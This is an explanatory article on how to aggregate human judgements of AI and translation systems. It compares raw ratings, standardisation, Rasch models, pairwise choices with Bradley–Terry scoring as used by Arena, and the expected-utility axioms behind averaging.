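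Machine translation may come close to meeting Boutilier's condition. A sentence has few correct translations, so a professional's version can serve as the best output and a plainly wrong translation as the worst. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point to WMT, an annual translation competition that has used continuous scales, reference translations and professional translators since 2017. The references mark the top of the scale, but raters would also need an example of a bad translation to fix the bottom.

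Story writing is different, because a horror fan and a romance fan will not choose the same best story. Suppose the researcher picks one story anyway and fixes its value at 100. If one reader considers it the best possible, but another places it halfway between the worst and the best, every difference the second reader sees will count double. That reader would also need ratings of up to 200 for stories they like better.

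### Standardising turns the example into a vote

A common remedy is to standardise the ratings, which means replacing each rating r by

z = (r − m) / s,

where m is the mean of the participant's own ratings and s is their standard deviation. Every participant then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, however harsh they are and however much of the scale they use.

Ann's ratings have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 30, so they become −1 for X and +1 for Y. Ben's and Cara's each have a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 3, so they become +1 for X and −1 for Y. X now has the higher average, 0.33 to −0.33. With only two ratings per person, the preferred system always gets +1 and the other −1, so standardising gives the same result as counting votes.

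If participants rate several outputs from each system, the result is no longer exactly a vote, because consistent preferences count for more. Someone who gives all of X's outputs 50 and all of Y's 70 has a standardised gap of 2. Someone who rates two outputs of X at 40 and 60 and two of Y at 60 and 80 also has a 20-point gap on average, but a standardised gap of 1.4.

Standardising assumes that everyone's utilities vary equally across the outputs. In the example, it gives the wrong winner if Ann really does care ten times as much as Ben and Cara, whereas the raw average gives the wrong winner if she merely uses more of the scale. Subtracting each participant's mean without dividing by the standard deviation corrects for some participants being harsher than others, but Y still leads by 16 points.

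Ethayarajh and Jurafsky object that participants' scores need not follow a normal distribution. The shape of the distribution can matter even if participants satisfy Boutilier's condition. Suppose two people both give the worst output 0 and the best 100, but one rates half the outputs 0 and half 100, while the other rates one output 0, one 100 and eight 50. Their standard deviations are 50 and 22.4. After standardising, the distance from worst to best is 2 for the first person and 4.5 for the second, so standardising has put two people who shared a scale onto different ones.

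Standardising is useless if each participant rates only one system. Every participant's average is then 0, and so is every system's, no matter how good the systems are.

### References help, but people still use the scale differently

A researcher can also give participants a reference output to compare the others with. In relative magnitude estimation, the reference has a fixed score, such as 100, and an output that seems twice as good gets 200. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky consider this a partial solution, because a single arbitrary reference is not provably enough. The reference fixes one point on each person's scale but doesn't determine the size of their units. If Ann, Ben and Cara all rate the reference 65, and Ben rates X 3 points higher, we still don't know whether his 3 points equal 3 of Ann's or 30.

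A ratio such as "twice as good" only makes sense if the scale has a meaningful zero, and the zero of cardinal utilities is arbitrary. Asking for ratios to avoid this problem therefore assumes that participants share a zero as well as a reference.

Having a reference for each step of the scale should work better than having only one. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this with 15 specialists in Chinese painting. Each specialist rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including brushwork and composition. They first studied reference paintings that illustrated the score levels for each quality, and could look at them again at any time.

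The specialists still used the scale very differently. Their mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. If the extreme scores were split evenly between 1 and 5, and the rest evenly among 2, 3 and 4, the standard deviation for the specialist with 81% would be nearly twice that of the specialist with 10%. The specialist with 81% would then have much more influence on a raw average.

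Some of this variation may come from the paintings, because each panel of five specialists judged a different category, such as landscapes. But Zhao and colleagues chose good, medium and poor paintings in every category, so the paintings are unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 10% and 81%. No group worked without references, so the references may have helped considerably, but they clearly did not make the specialists use the scale in the same way.

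### Estimating harshness with a Rasch model

Instead of adjusting ratings before averaging them, a researcher can estimate each participant's harshness and each system's quality together. The many-facet Rasch model does this. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use it to measure how hateful social media comments are, and Katoch and colleagues use it to compare AI systems. For a study of systems, the formula is

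log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ,

where P(k) is the probability that participant j gives system n a rating of k for its output on prompt i. The four terms have the following meanings:

- θₙ is the quality of the system. A better system is more likely to get the higher of two neighbouring ratings.
- δᵢ is the difficulty of the prompt, which lowers the ratings of all systems.
- αⱼ is the participant's severity, or harshness.
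- τₖ is the threshold for moving from k − 1 to k. The thresholds need not be equally spaced.

For example, suppose a system's quality is 1, the prompt's difficulty is 0 and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.5. For a strict participant with a severity of 1, the right-hand side is 1 − 0 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, so a 4 is 0.6 times as likely as a 3. For a lenient participant with a severity of −1, the right-hand side is 1.5, so a 4 is 4.5 times as likely as a 3. The severity term accounts for this difference, so having a lenient participant does not raise a system's estimated quality.

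The model can separate quality from severity only if some participants rate more than one system. If everyone who rates X rates nothing else, raising X's quality by 1 and their severities by 1 leaves every predicted rating unchanged, so more ratings of this kind can't distinguish a better system from stricter raters. People who rate both X and another system make the comparison possible, because the same severity applies to both of their ratings.

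A more serious limitation is that a participant's severity shifts all their thresholds by the same amount. This can describe someone who is harsh, but not someone who gives mostly 1s and 5s. In the example with Ann, Ben and Cara, everyone rated both systems, so correcting for severity achieves nothing. Researchers can estimate separate thresholds for each participant, but then, as with standardising, they must decide whether wide use of the scale reflects strong feelings or habit.

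Rasch models also assume that the difference in quality between two systems is the same for every participant and prompt, so they cannot describe people with opposite tastes. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that when the model fits badly, researchers in this tradition keep the model unchanged and treat the poor fit as information about the questions or the people who answered them.

The hate speech data shows how useful such checks can be. In the original study, 11,143 people judged 50,070 comments by answering ten questions, nine of which offered five answers. The thresholds between answers were badly calibrated for some questions, so the researchers merged answers, reducing the question about genocide from five answers to two. Sachdeva and Boudol then put the original questions to nine AI models. On the question about violence, the models agreed well with one another (0.76, where 1 is perfect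 agreement), but their thresholds were in the wrong order. This means that an answer in the middle of the scale was never the most likely one for any comment. High agreement therefore doesn't show that people or models are using every step of a scale as intended.

Katoch and colleagues reanalysed MT-Bench, a chatbot test scored by AI judges, and found that correcting for the judges' biases changed the order of about one in ten pairs of systems. The biases were mostly towards answers in a particular position, longer answers and models from the judge's own company, so we cannot infer from this result how much human harshness matters.

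### The cost of not knowing people's thresholds

Differences in scale use also have an advantage. When people answer yes or no to whether an output is good enough, their answers can only divide the outputs into two groups if everyone draws the line in the same place, but can reveal a finer ranking if people draw it in different places. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) works out how many people this takes.

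In one model, each of n items has a score between 0 and 1, and each person has an unknown threshold. A person approves of an item exactly when its score is above their threshold. Everyone agrees on the true order, and nobody makes mistakes. To tell two items apart, a researcher needs someone whose threshold lies between the two scores.

If the scores are random, the expected number of people needed for a perfect ranking is infinite, even for a few items. When thresholds are spread evenly and two neighbouring scores are a distance d apart, it takes 1/d people on average to find one with a threshold between them. Tiny gaps are common enough that the average of 1/d over the random scores is infinite.

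The number of people needed for a nearly perfect ranking grows in proportion to n², where n is the number of items. With 100 items, and with scores and thresholds spread evenly at random, 1,000 people would leave about nine pairs of neighbouring items unseparated, and 10,000 people would leave about one. More people are needed if their thresholds tend to lie where there are few items. If a researcher can instead ask people which of two items is better, the number of comparisons needed grows only in proportion to n log n, because thresholds don't affect the answers.

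The n² result matters little for a study of two or three systems, but it becomes relevant when a researcher wants to rank many systems, or many individual outputs, from coarse ratings. The result applies to an idealised case, whereas real participants disagree about the order, make mistakes and usually have more than two answers to choose from.

### Standards that rise over time

People can also use a scale differently from one study to the next. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and compare answers from two anonymous AI models. Visitors can vote for either answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. Visitors who say both are bad are judging the answers against a standard, as they would in a rating, and not just against each other.

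The researchers selected 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions did not change. Within the same pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, mid-2023 and 2024. The share rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

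Since the models stayed the same, the rise had to come from the prompts, the way companies ran the models, the website or the voters. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in ways that should have removed most of the rise if one of these explanations were correct.

| Possible cause | Votes compared | Rise per month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Votes on easy English prompts with a single question and answer | 1.30 |
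| Changes in how companies ran the models | Votes on models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the website | Votes between one change to the page and the next | 1.03 |
| New voters replacing old ones | Votes by the same voter at different times | 1.90 |
| New voters with different tastes | Votes by the same voter on the same pair of models | 2.30 |

The rise persisted in every case, which suggests that voters became harsher. People who arrived later were also harsher from the start. For the same pair of models, the chance that a visitor's first recorded vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points with each later month of arrival. They probably brought higher standards from using AI elsewhere.

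Voters' choices between answers were much steadier. Among the votes in 2024 that picked a winner, the stronger model won about 66.5%, with no upward or downward trend. (Its share had fallen in the first months of the data, when there were few votes.)

The data contains no prompt texts, so the prompts may have become harder in ways the researchers could not measure. They identified voters by network address, which several people can share. They also could not tell whether voters had raised their standards or were reading more carefully and noticing more flaws. In either case, comparing this year's ratings of a new system with last year's ratings of an old one would be misleading. At the measured rate, a pair of models that voters rejected 17% of the time would be rejected about 38% of the time a year later, even if neither model had changed.

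The solution is to have people judge something unchanged in both periods. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 models with many votes, 17 of which appeared to be getting significantly worse. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in voters' harshness from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change from the model's own results. The average worsening fell from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month, although three models still showed a significant worsening.

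In a smaller study, a researcher can save a set of old prompts and outputs and have the new participants rate them alongside the new ones. This works if standards have changed by the same amount for old and new outputs. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the unadjusted results as well, because if people now need more from AI systems, an unchanged system does serve them less well than before.

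## Replacing ratings with choices between two outputs

Harshness, a narrow range and uneven steps affect the ratings a participant gives, but not which of two outputs they prefer. Many researchers therefore ask participants only to choose the better output instead of rating each one. These choices are easier to compare between people, and people often agree on them slightly more, but they don't show how much better the chosen output is.

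### Why scale use stops mattering

Suppose a participant turns the utility u of an output into a rating f(u), where f is any function that gives better outputs higher numbers. Then

f(u(x)) > f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) > u(y).

The participant picks the same output whatever f is, so f can differ between participants and even from one pair to the next. When Ann, Ben and Cara choose between X and Y, X gets two of the three votes, whether Ann has a strong preference or just uses more of the scale. Choosing also avoids the rounding in ratings, because a participant who would rate both outputs 3 can still pick the better one. On Chatbot Arena, voters' choices stayed steady in 2024 even as their standards rose.

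Other habits can still affect a choice, such as favouring the output on the left. In the study of Chinese paintings by Zhao and colleagues, the same specialists also made paired choices, and each picked the painting labelled A between 53% and 70% of the time. This may be a habit, or the better paintings may have had that label more often. Researchers can stop such a habit from favouring one system by randomising which side each system's output appears on.

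### Win rates and Bradley–Terry scores

With two systems, the win rate is enough. With more, it depends on the opponents. A system that wins 70% of its comparisons against weak systems may be worse than one that wins half of its comparisons against strong ones. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by giving each system a score s, so that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

Two systems with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so the researcher can set any one score to 0.

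Suppose participants compare three systems, with 100 votes on each pair.

| Pair | Votes | Share for the first system | Share in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 to 40 | 60% | 57% |
| B and C | 70 to 30 | 70% | 67% |
| A and C | 70 to 30 | 70% | 73% |

Software finds the scores that make these votes most probable. At those scores, each system's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. If all three scores start at 0, the model predicts 100 wins for each system, but A won 130, B won 110 and C won 60. The software therefore raises A's and B's scores, lowers C's, recalculates the predictions and repeats this until the totals match. With C's score fixed at 0, A scores 0.99 and B scores 0.71.

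The fitted shares differ from the real ones because the model requires odds to multiply. The votes give A odds of 1.5 to 1 over B, and B odds of 2.33 to 1 over C. Multiplying these gives A odds of 3.5 to 1 over C, or 78%, but A won only 70%. No three scores can reproduce all three results, so the fitted scores only approximate them. Majorities can even be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

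If every pair gets the same number of votes, ranking by Bradley–Terry scores gives the same order as ranking by total wins. The model is most useful when voters compare some pairs much more often than others, as they do on a public leaderboard.

### How Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, fits a Bradley–Terry model to its visitors' votes. Visitors can also compare models they select by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, those votes don't count towards the ranking. Arena's ranking code, released when the company was called LMArena, extends the model with terms for features of the answers. Arena uses these terms for "style control", which estimates how much voters favour long or heavily formatted answers and removes that advantage from the scores.

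A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it appears on the leaderboard, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing in a comparison, but Arena sometimes adjusts these chances. It also gives votes different weights when fitting the scores, so that the choice of pairs doesn't bias them.

Arena shows each model's rank alongside the range of ranks that the uncertainty in the scores allows. A model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose entire confidence interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper bound is higher than its lower bound. A model in third place with a range of 1 to 6 may therefore be no worse than the leader.

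The site no longer bases its rankings only on human votes. In July 2026, Arena launched a ranking by automatic judges, which it built from millions of past votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes scores for AI agents based on measured behaviour, such as how reliably a model uses the command line.

### What a tie option changes

Suppose that in 100 comparisons, participants prefer X 30 times, prefer Y 20 times and declare a tie 50 times. X's win rate is 60% if the researcher drops the ties and 55% if the researcher counts each tie as half a win for each system. Both figures are valid, but a reader who sees only one needs to know how the researcher treated ties.

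Davidson's extension of the Bradley–Terry model treats a tie as a third outcome. If d is X's score minus Y's, the chances of a win for X, a tie and a win for Y are in the proportions

e^(d/2) : ν : e^(−d/2),

where a larger ν means more ties. In the example, d is 0.41 and ν is 2.04. Dropping the ties also gives a lead of 0.41, whereas counting them as half wins gives only 0.20, because every tie pulls the result towards even.

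A tie option helps separate indifference from disagreement. If X and Y each win half the votes, participants may have strong but opposing preferences, or most may not care. Jepsen and Jensen (2026), in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, asked 92 listeners to compare recordings that different systems had cleaned of noise, and let them answer "no preference". Listeners preferred one of the recordings in 68% of trials. The average share of trials with a preference ranged from 51% to 84% across pairs of systems. Jepsen and Jensen report this share separately from the direction of preference, which is the share of wins minus the share of losses.

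Allowing ties also brings back a little of the problem with scales, because participants must decide how small a difference counts as a tie. Zhao's specialists called ties in 0% to 26% of pairs, and those with higher rates agreed less with the rest of their panel. If ties count as half wins, people who call many ties have less influence on the result.

### Testing whether one score per model is enough

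The rule that odds multiply follows from the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. Economists have long known that the rule probably fails when two of the options are nearly identical. Those two differ in only a few details, so people comparing them can see clearly which is better. When people compare either one with something quite different, personal taste matters more and the votes split more evenly.

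AI companies regularly release near-copies of their own models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested whether Arena votes break the rule for such pairs. They used a log of 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they labelled each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two other models from the same company, or unrelated. They then fitted

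log-odds that i beats j = k·(sᵢ − sⱼ),

with k set to 1 for unrelated pairs and a separate k for each kind of related pair. If one score per model were enough, every k would be 1.

| Relation between the models | k, without ties | 95% interval | k, with ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.19 |
| Sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.10 |
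| Other models from the same company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.06 |

Votes between related models are more one-sided than the models' scores imply. With a k of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. For example, the larger version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of 7,797 votes that picked a winner, but their results against the same other models implied only 60.3%. The effect is smaller when ties count as half wins, as Arena counts them, because visitors declare more ties between related models (43% to 44% for versions and sizes, against 35% for unrelated models).

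The pattern persisted when Bakshi and colleagues looked only at English prompts, looked only at coding prompts, or let each model's score change from week to week. In a smaller set of votes on newer models from 2025, the three values were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together, these values differed from 1 by more than chance would explain, but there were too few votes to establish each value separately.

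The failure hardly affects the leaderboard as a whole. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. Correcting for relatedness changed scores by at most 8 points, on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. That is enough to move a 50% chance of winning to about 51%. No two related models swapped places.

A company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one should compare the two directly instead of inferring the win rate from their scores. In Bakshi's simulations, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other models left an error of 2.5 points however many the researchers added.

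Since Arena shows only two answers at a time, its votes can test whether odds multiply but not the full axiom. To vary the number of options, Bakshi and colleagues had four AI judges choose among three answers. When the third answer came from a near-copy of one of the other two models, it took votes mostly from that model, which the axiom rules out. But the effect was small. Compared with adding an unrelated answer of similar strength, adding the near-copy raised the odds of the other model over the copied one by about 10%. When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

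### Whether people agree more when they choose

Zhao and colleagues ran one of the most direct comparisons of the two methods. Their 15 specialists rated the paintings on five qualities, rested for two days, then compared pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities. Each panel of five judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in its category. The researchers turned each specialist's choices into a ranking and measured how well the rankings within a panel matched, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Average agreement was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for choices in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

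A ranking built from hundreds of choices may be steadier simply because it uses more answers, so the researchers also compared single judgements. They used each specialist's ratings to infer which painting in each pair that person would have picked, counting equal ratings as ties. All five specialists agreed on 42% of pairs when they chose directly, but on 29% when their choices were inferred from ratings. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.37 for direct choices and 0.31 for inferred ones. The specialists always rated first, so they knew the paintings better when they chose, which may explain some of the difference.

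The choices took about 108 hours in total and the ratings about 7. Three specialists could finish their ratings in about an hour and a half, and their ranking had an average correlation of 0.91 with the full panel's. One specialist needed about seven hours to make all the choices, and the corresponding correlation was 0.86. These correlations are inflated because each full panel includes the people being compared with it, but they suggest that ratings can give more information per hour when there are many items to rank. The difference in time is much smaller in a study of two systems, where 100 prompts require either 100 choices or 200 ratings.

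In an older experiment, described in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, Checco and Demartini (2016) had 600 crowdworkers judge ten popular paintings with one to five stars, with any positive whole number, and by choosing between the paintings in all 45 pairs. Each participant then saw the three resulting rankings, without being told which was which, and picked the one that best matched their taste. Leaving out ties, 243 picked the ranking from their choices, 107 the one from stars and 98 the one from free numbers. With only five possible star ratings, some of the ten paintings had to share a rating, which may partly explain why fewer participants picked the ranking from stars than the one from choices.

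Choosing between two outputs helped professional translators much less. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three people judge each translation in three ways: marking and classifying the errors in one translation at a time, doing the same with two translations side by side, and saying only which of two translations was better and whether it was much better. The researchers reduced every judgement to "better", "worse" or "equal" and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

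| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Marking errors, two side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

Agreement barely rose when translators only chose the better translation. It rose most, at least for German, when they saw two translations together but still marked every error. Seeing both made them more consistent, because a translator working on one text at a time may mark a mistake in one and miss the same mistake in the next. For Chinese, when two translations contained the same error, translators marked it with the same span, type and severity 24% of the time if they saw one translation at a time and 67% if they saw both.

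All three methods ranked the two systems in the same order in nine of the ten pairs that Song and colleagues tested. In the tenth, simple choice reversed the order, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. They estimate that choosing costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, so it may be worthwhile even with almost no gain in agreement. However, a choice does not show what is wrong with the losing translation.

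### Scoring several translations side by side

WMT, the annual translation competition, used to have people rank five translations at a time, but later moved to scores from 0 to 100 and to marking errors. Error Span Annotation, a common current method, combines the two by having the annotator mark minor and major errors in one translation and then score it from 0 to 100. Scores are more practical than rankings when a competition has too many systems to show together. An average rank penalizes a system that happens to appear beside the strongest competitors, and correcting for this requires a statistical model such as Bradley–Terry.

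*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) kept the scores but showed several translations of the same document together. The annotators, all professional translators, marked errors and scored each translation in steps of 5, with a description for each part of the scale. For example, 45 to 60 meant that a translation conveyed the main ideas but needed substantial revision. The main test covered ten sets of English-to-Japanese translations, one of them by a human, and varied how many translations of a document the annotators saw at once.

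| Translations shown together | Seconds per passage | Average gap between two annotators' scores | Average gap when one annotator scored twice | Stability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 |

Showing three translations together saved 31% of the time and brought different annotators' scores 3 points closer. Annotators were no more consistent with themselves when they saw three translations than when they saw one, and they were clearly less consistent when they saw two. The match between a ranking from part of the data and the ranking from all of it, shown in the last column, hardly changed.

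People may score a translation lower when it appears beside a better one. Zouhar and colleagues found that the same translation scored between 0.2 and 1.4 points lower beside stronger translations than beside weaker ones. Shuffling the systems spreads this effect among them.

Contrastive ESA still collects ratings, so averaging its scores requires the same assumptions about equal steps and shared scales, though seeing the translations together helps annotators apply their own scale consistently. Scores from different layouts aren't interchangeable. The best system averaged 80.4 when annotators saw one translation at a time and 83.2 when they saw three, and the human translation moved from fifth place to third.

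### What a choice leaves out

Suppose system X gives slightly better answers than Y on 90 of 100 prompts and dangerous ones on the other ten. Participants would rate X's good answers 72, its dangerous ones 5 and all of Y's answers 70. X wins 90% of the choices, although its average rating is 65.3 and Y's is 70. The choices show that X lost ten times, but not how serious the losses were. A researcher who worries about rare failures has to ask participants about them separately.

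Strength can also get lost when people or tasks differ. In the Bradley–Terry model, people don't always choose the output with the higher utility. They choose it more reliably when the difference is large. For one person and one prompt, the chance of choosing X is

P(X) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u(X) − u(Y))),

where β describes how reliably people notice differences in utility. Call β times the difference the scaled difference, and suppose that it is +2 in 60% of cases and −4 in the other 40%. The average is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so Y has the higher average utility. But X wins 88.1% of votes in the cases that favour it and 1.8% in the rest, so its overall share is

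0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536.

X wins 53.6% of the votes and gets the higher Bradley–Terry score. If the scaled difference had been −0.4 in every case, X would have won only 40%. The reversal occurs because a probability can't fall below zero. When a difference goes from −2 to −4, X's chance of winning the vote drops only from 12% to 2%, so a stronger preference for Y takes few more votes away from X.

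The problem shrinks when all differences are small, because the curve that turns differences into probabilities is almost straight in that range. With scaled differences of +0.2 and −0.4 in the same proportions, X wins 49.0% of the votes and Y correctly comes out ahead.

Collecting votes from more people doesn't solve the problem if each person votes only once. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) proved this in *Distortion of AI Alignment* by constructing a population in which every vote looks like a coin toss. For example, suppose β is 5 and there are ten systems, one of which is a specialist tool. For 20% of people, the tool has a utility of 1 and each of the other systems has a utility of 0. For the remaining 80%, the tool has a utility of 0 and each of the others has a utility of 0.1.

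The tool's average utility is 0.20, and that of every other system is 0.08. Against any other system, the tool wins 99.3% of votes from the minority and 37.8% from the majority, which is almost exactly 50% overall. (A tiny change in the group sizes makes it exact.) The other systems also win half their votes against each other, since everyone finds them equally good. With every pair tied, no method of counting single votes can identify the specialist tool, although its average utility is 2.5 times that of any other system.

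In general, with one vote per person and many systems, no method can guarantee that the best system's average utility is less than

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

times that of the system it selects. This factor is close to 1 when β is small and 2.5 when β is 5. For the Bradley–Terry ranking the guarantee is weaker still, and for large β the best system can have roughly β times the average utility of the one ranked first. Gölz and colleagues point out that this applies to leaderboards such as Arena's, where people with different needs bring different tasks. These are worst cases, so they don't show that Arena's current leader is a poor choice, only that the votes can't rule it out.

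### Recovering strength from repeated choices

If the same person could judge the same pair many times, how consistently they chose would show the strength of their preference. The scaled difference is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is that person's chance of picking X. Someone who picks X 88% of the time has a scaled difference of +2, and someone who picks it 2% of the time has a difference of about −4. With one vote from each person, a researcher learns only the average of the p's. With repeated votes, the researcher can estimate each person's p and convert it into a scaled difference before averaging.

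In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) worked out how many votes are needed for each combination of person and task to rank the systems. This number grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two systems. Halving the gap therefore adds only a fixed number of votes per combination, but their methods also need about four times as many combinations.

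The conversion has to be done carefully. A simple approach is to estimate each person's difference within the range of possible values and then average the estimates. But someone whose true difference is at the top of the range can only be underestimated, so the errors don't cancel out, and the number of repeats can grow in proportion to 1/Δ² instead. One of the better methods gives a person who picks X in W of d votes the value

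H(W) − H(d − W),

where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0. With a single vote, this is +1 for X or −1 for Y, so in the example with scaled differences of +2 and −4, X still leads by 0.07 on average. As the number of repeats rises, the average moves towards the true value of −0.4, but slowly. It first favours Y at twelve repeats, and at thirty it is about −0.2.

No method can do fundamentally better, because a researcher can learn only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵈ from d votes per person. Two populations can match on all of these averages and still differ in which system has the higher average utility. But the researcher doesn't have to ask everyone the same number of times. Another of Aiyer and Shao's methods collects a random number of votes from each person, usually one or two but occasionally many, and gives extra weight to the rare long series. In one set of simulations,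 it needed an average of between 1 and 2.24 votes per person per task.

Existing leaderboard data contains few such repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, or fewer than three per user, and visitors usually vote on different prompts and models each time.

The method also assumes that β is known and is the same for everyone. If one person notices differences more reliably than another, their consistent choices will look like strong feelings, so one person's units are still hard to compare with another's. Finally, the repeated votes must be independent. Someone who sees the same two answers again will probably remember which one they chose, so twelve votes from that person may contain no more information than one.

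## Asking each participant how probable it is that one system is better

When participants rate outputs or choose between them, the researcher still has to decide how to combine their judgements into a verdict on the system. System-level probabilistic assessment (SPA), Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's method of averaging stated probabilities, leaves that decision to the participants.

### Who decides how outputs add up

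Suppose a participant reads stories that two systems wrote for the same five prompts. On a scale from 0 to 100, four of system X's stories are worth 80 to this participant and the fifth is worth 10. All of Y's stories are worth 70. Y has the higher average, 70 to 66, but X wins four of the five comparisons.

Which system is better depends on what the participant wants from it. Someone who plans to generate several stories and keep the best one should choose X, while someone who will publish every story unread should choose Y. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that there is no standard way to infer a preference between systems from preferences between their outputs.

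A researcher who averages ratings or counts wins applies the same rule to everyone's judgements. With SPA, each participant uses their own rule, which the researcher doesn't see. Two people who both give X a 30% chance of being better may have entirely different reasons, so it helps to ask them to explain their answers.

### Offensive outputs and the independence axiom

Averaging ratings relies on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think that people often break one of them, independence. In symbols, it requires that, for any systems X, Y and Z and any share p above 0 and up to 1,

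X ≽ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z,

where ≽ means "is at least as good as" and pX + (1 − p)Z is a combined system that passes a share p of the prompts to X and the rest to Z. (The version printed in their paper omits the p before Y.)

Expected utility always follows this rule, because Z contributes the same amount to both mixtures. The difference between the mixtures' expected utilities is p times the difference between those of X and Y. If X has an expected utility of 0.8 and Y has 0.6, and Z handles 2% of the prompts in both mixtures, X's lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.196 but cannot disappear.

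In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's example, Z produces offensive text. If a company would have to withdraw any chatbot that swears at customers, it can't use either mixture. They argue that the company is therefore indifferent between the two mixtures, even if it prefers X to Y.

One reply is to give offensive outputs a very low utility. Suppose that having no system has a utility of 0, an offensive output has a utility of −1,000, and all of Z's outputs are offensive. The mixtures then have expected utilities of about −19.2 and −19.4. A company that maximises expected utility will use neither, as in the example, without breaking any axiom. The example violates independence only if the company is indifferent between the two mixtures, and rejecting both doesn't show that it is.

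Some people may feel that no utility is low enough for an offensive output. With a utility of −1,000, X is still better than an inoffensive Y if fewer than about one in 5,000 of X's outputs are offensive. Someone who would reject X no matter how small that share was would violate the continuity axiom, but not independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* doubts that people really think this way. Many say they would never risk their lives for $10, yet would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

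Even absolute refusal is compatible with independence. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) restates Hausner's 1954 theorem that people who satisfy all the axioms except continuity can be described by a list of utilities, compared in order like the letters of words in a dictionary. The first number might measure how rarely a system is offensive, and the second how well it writes. The two mixtures contain the same share of offensive text, so they tie on the first number, and the one with X is preferred because it scores higher on the second.

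But a very low utility doesn't explain every violation. The best-known exception is a choice between lotteries that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
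| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 but L3 to L4. Independence rules this out, because the last column is the same within each pair, and without it L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4. Changing the utility of $0 doesn't help. Someone who maximises expected utility prefers L2 to L1 only if

0.34·u($2,400) > 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0),

and prefers L3 to L4 only if the opposite is true.

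People who choose this way care more about reducing the chance of getting nothing from 1% to 0% than from 67% to 66%. Users of AI systems may have a good reason to do the same. Nobody needs to check a translation system's work if it never makes a serious mistake. But if one in every hundred documents contains a serious mistake, somebody has to check them all, and a rate of two in every hundred would add little work.

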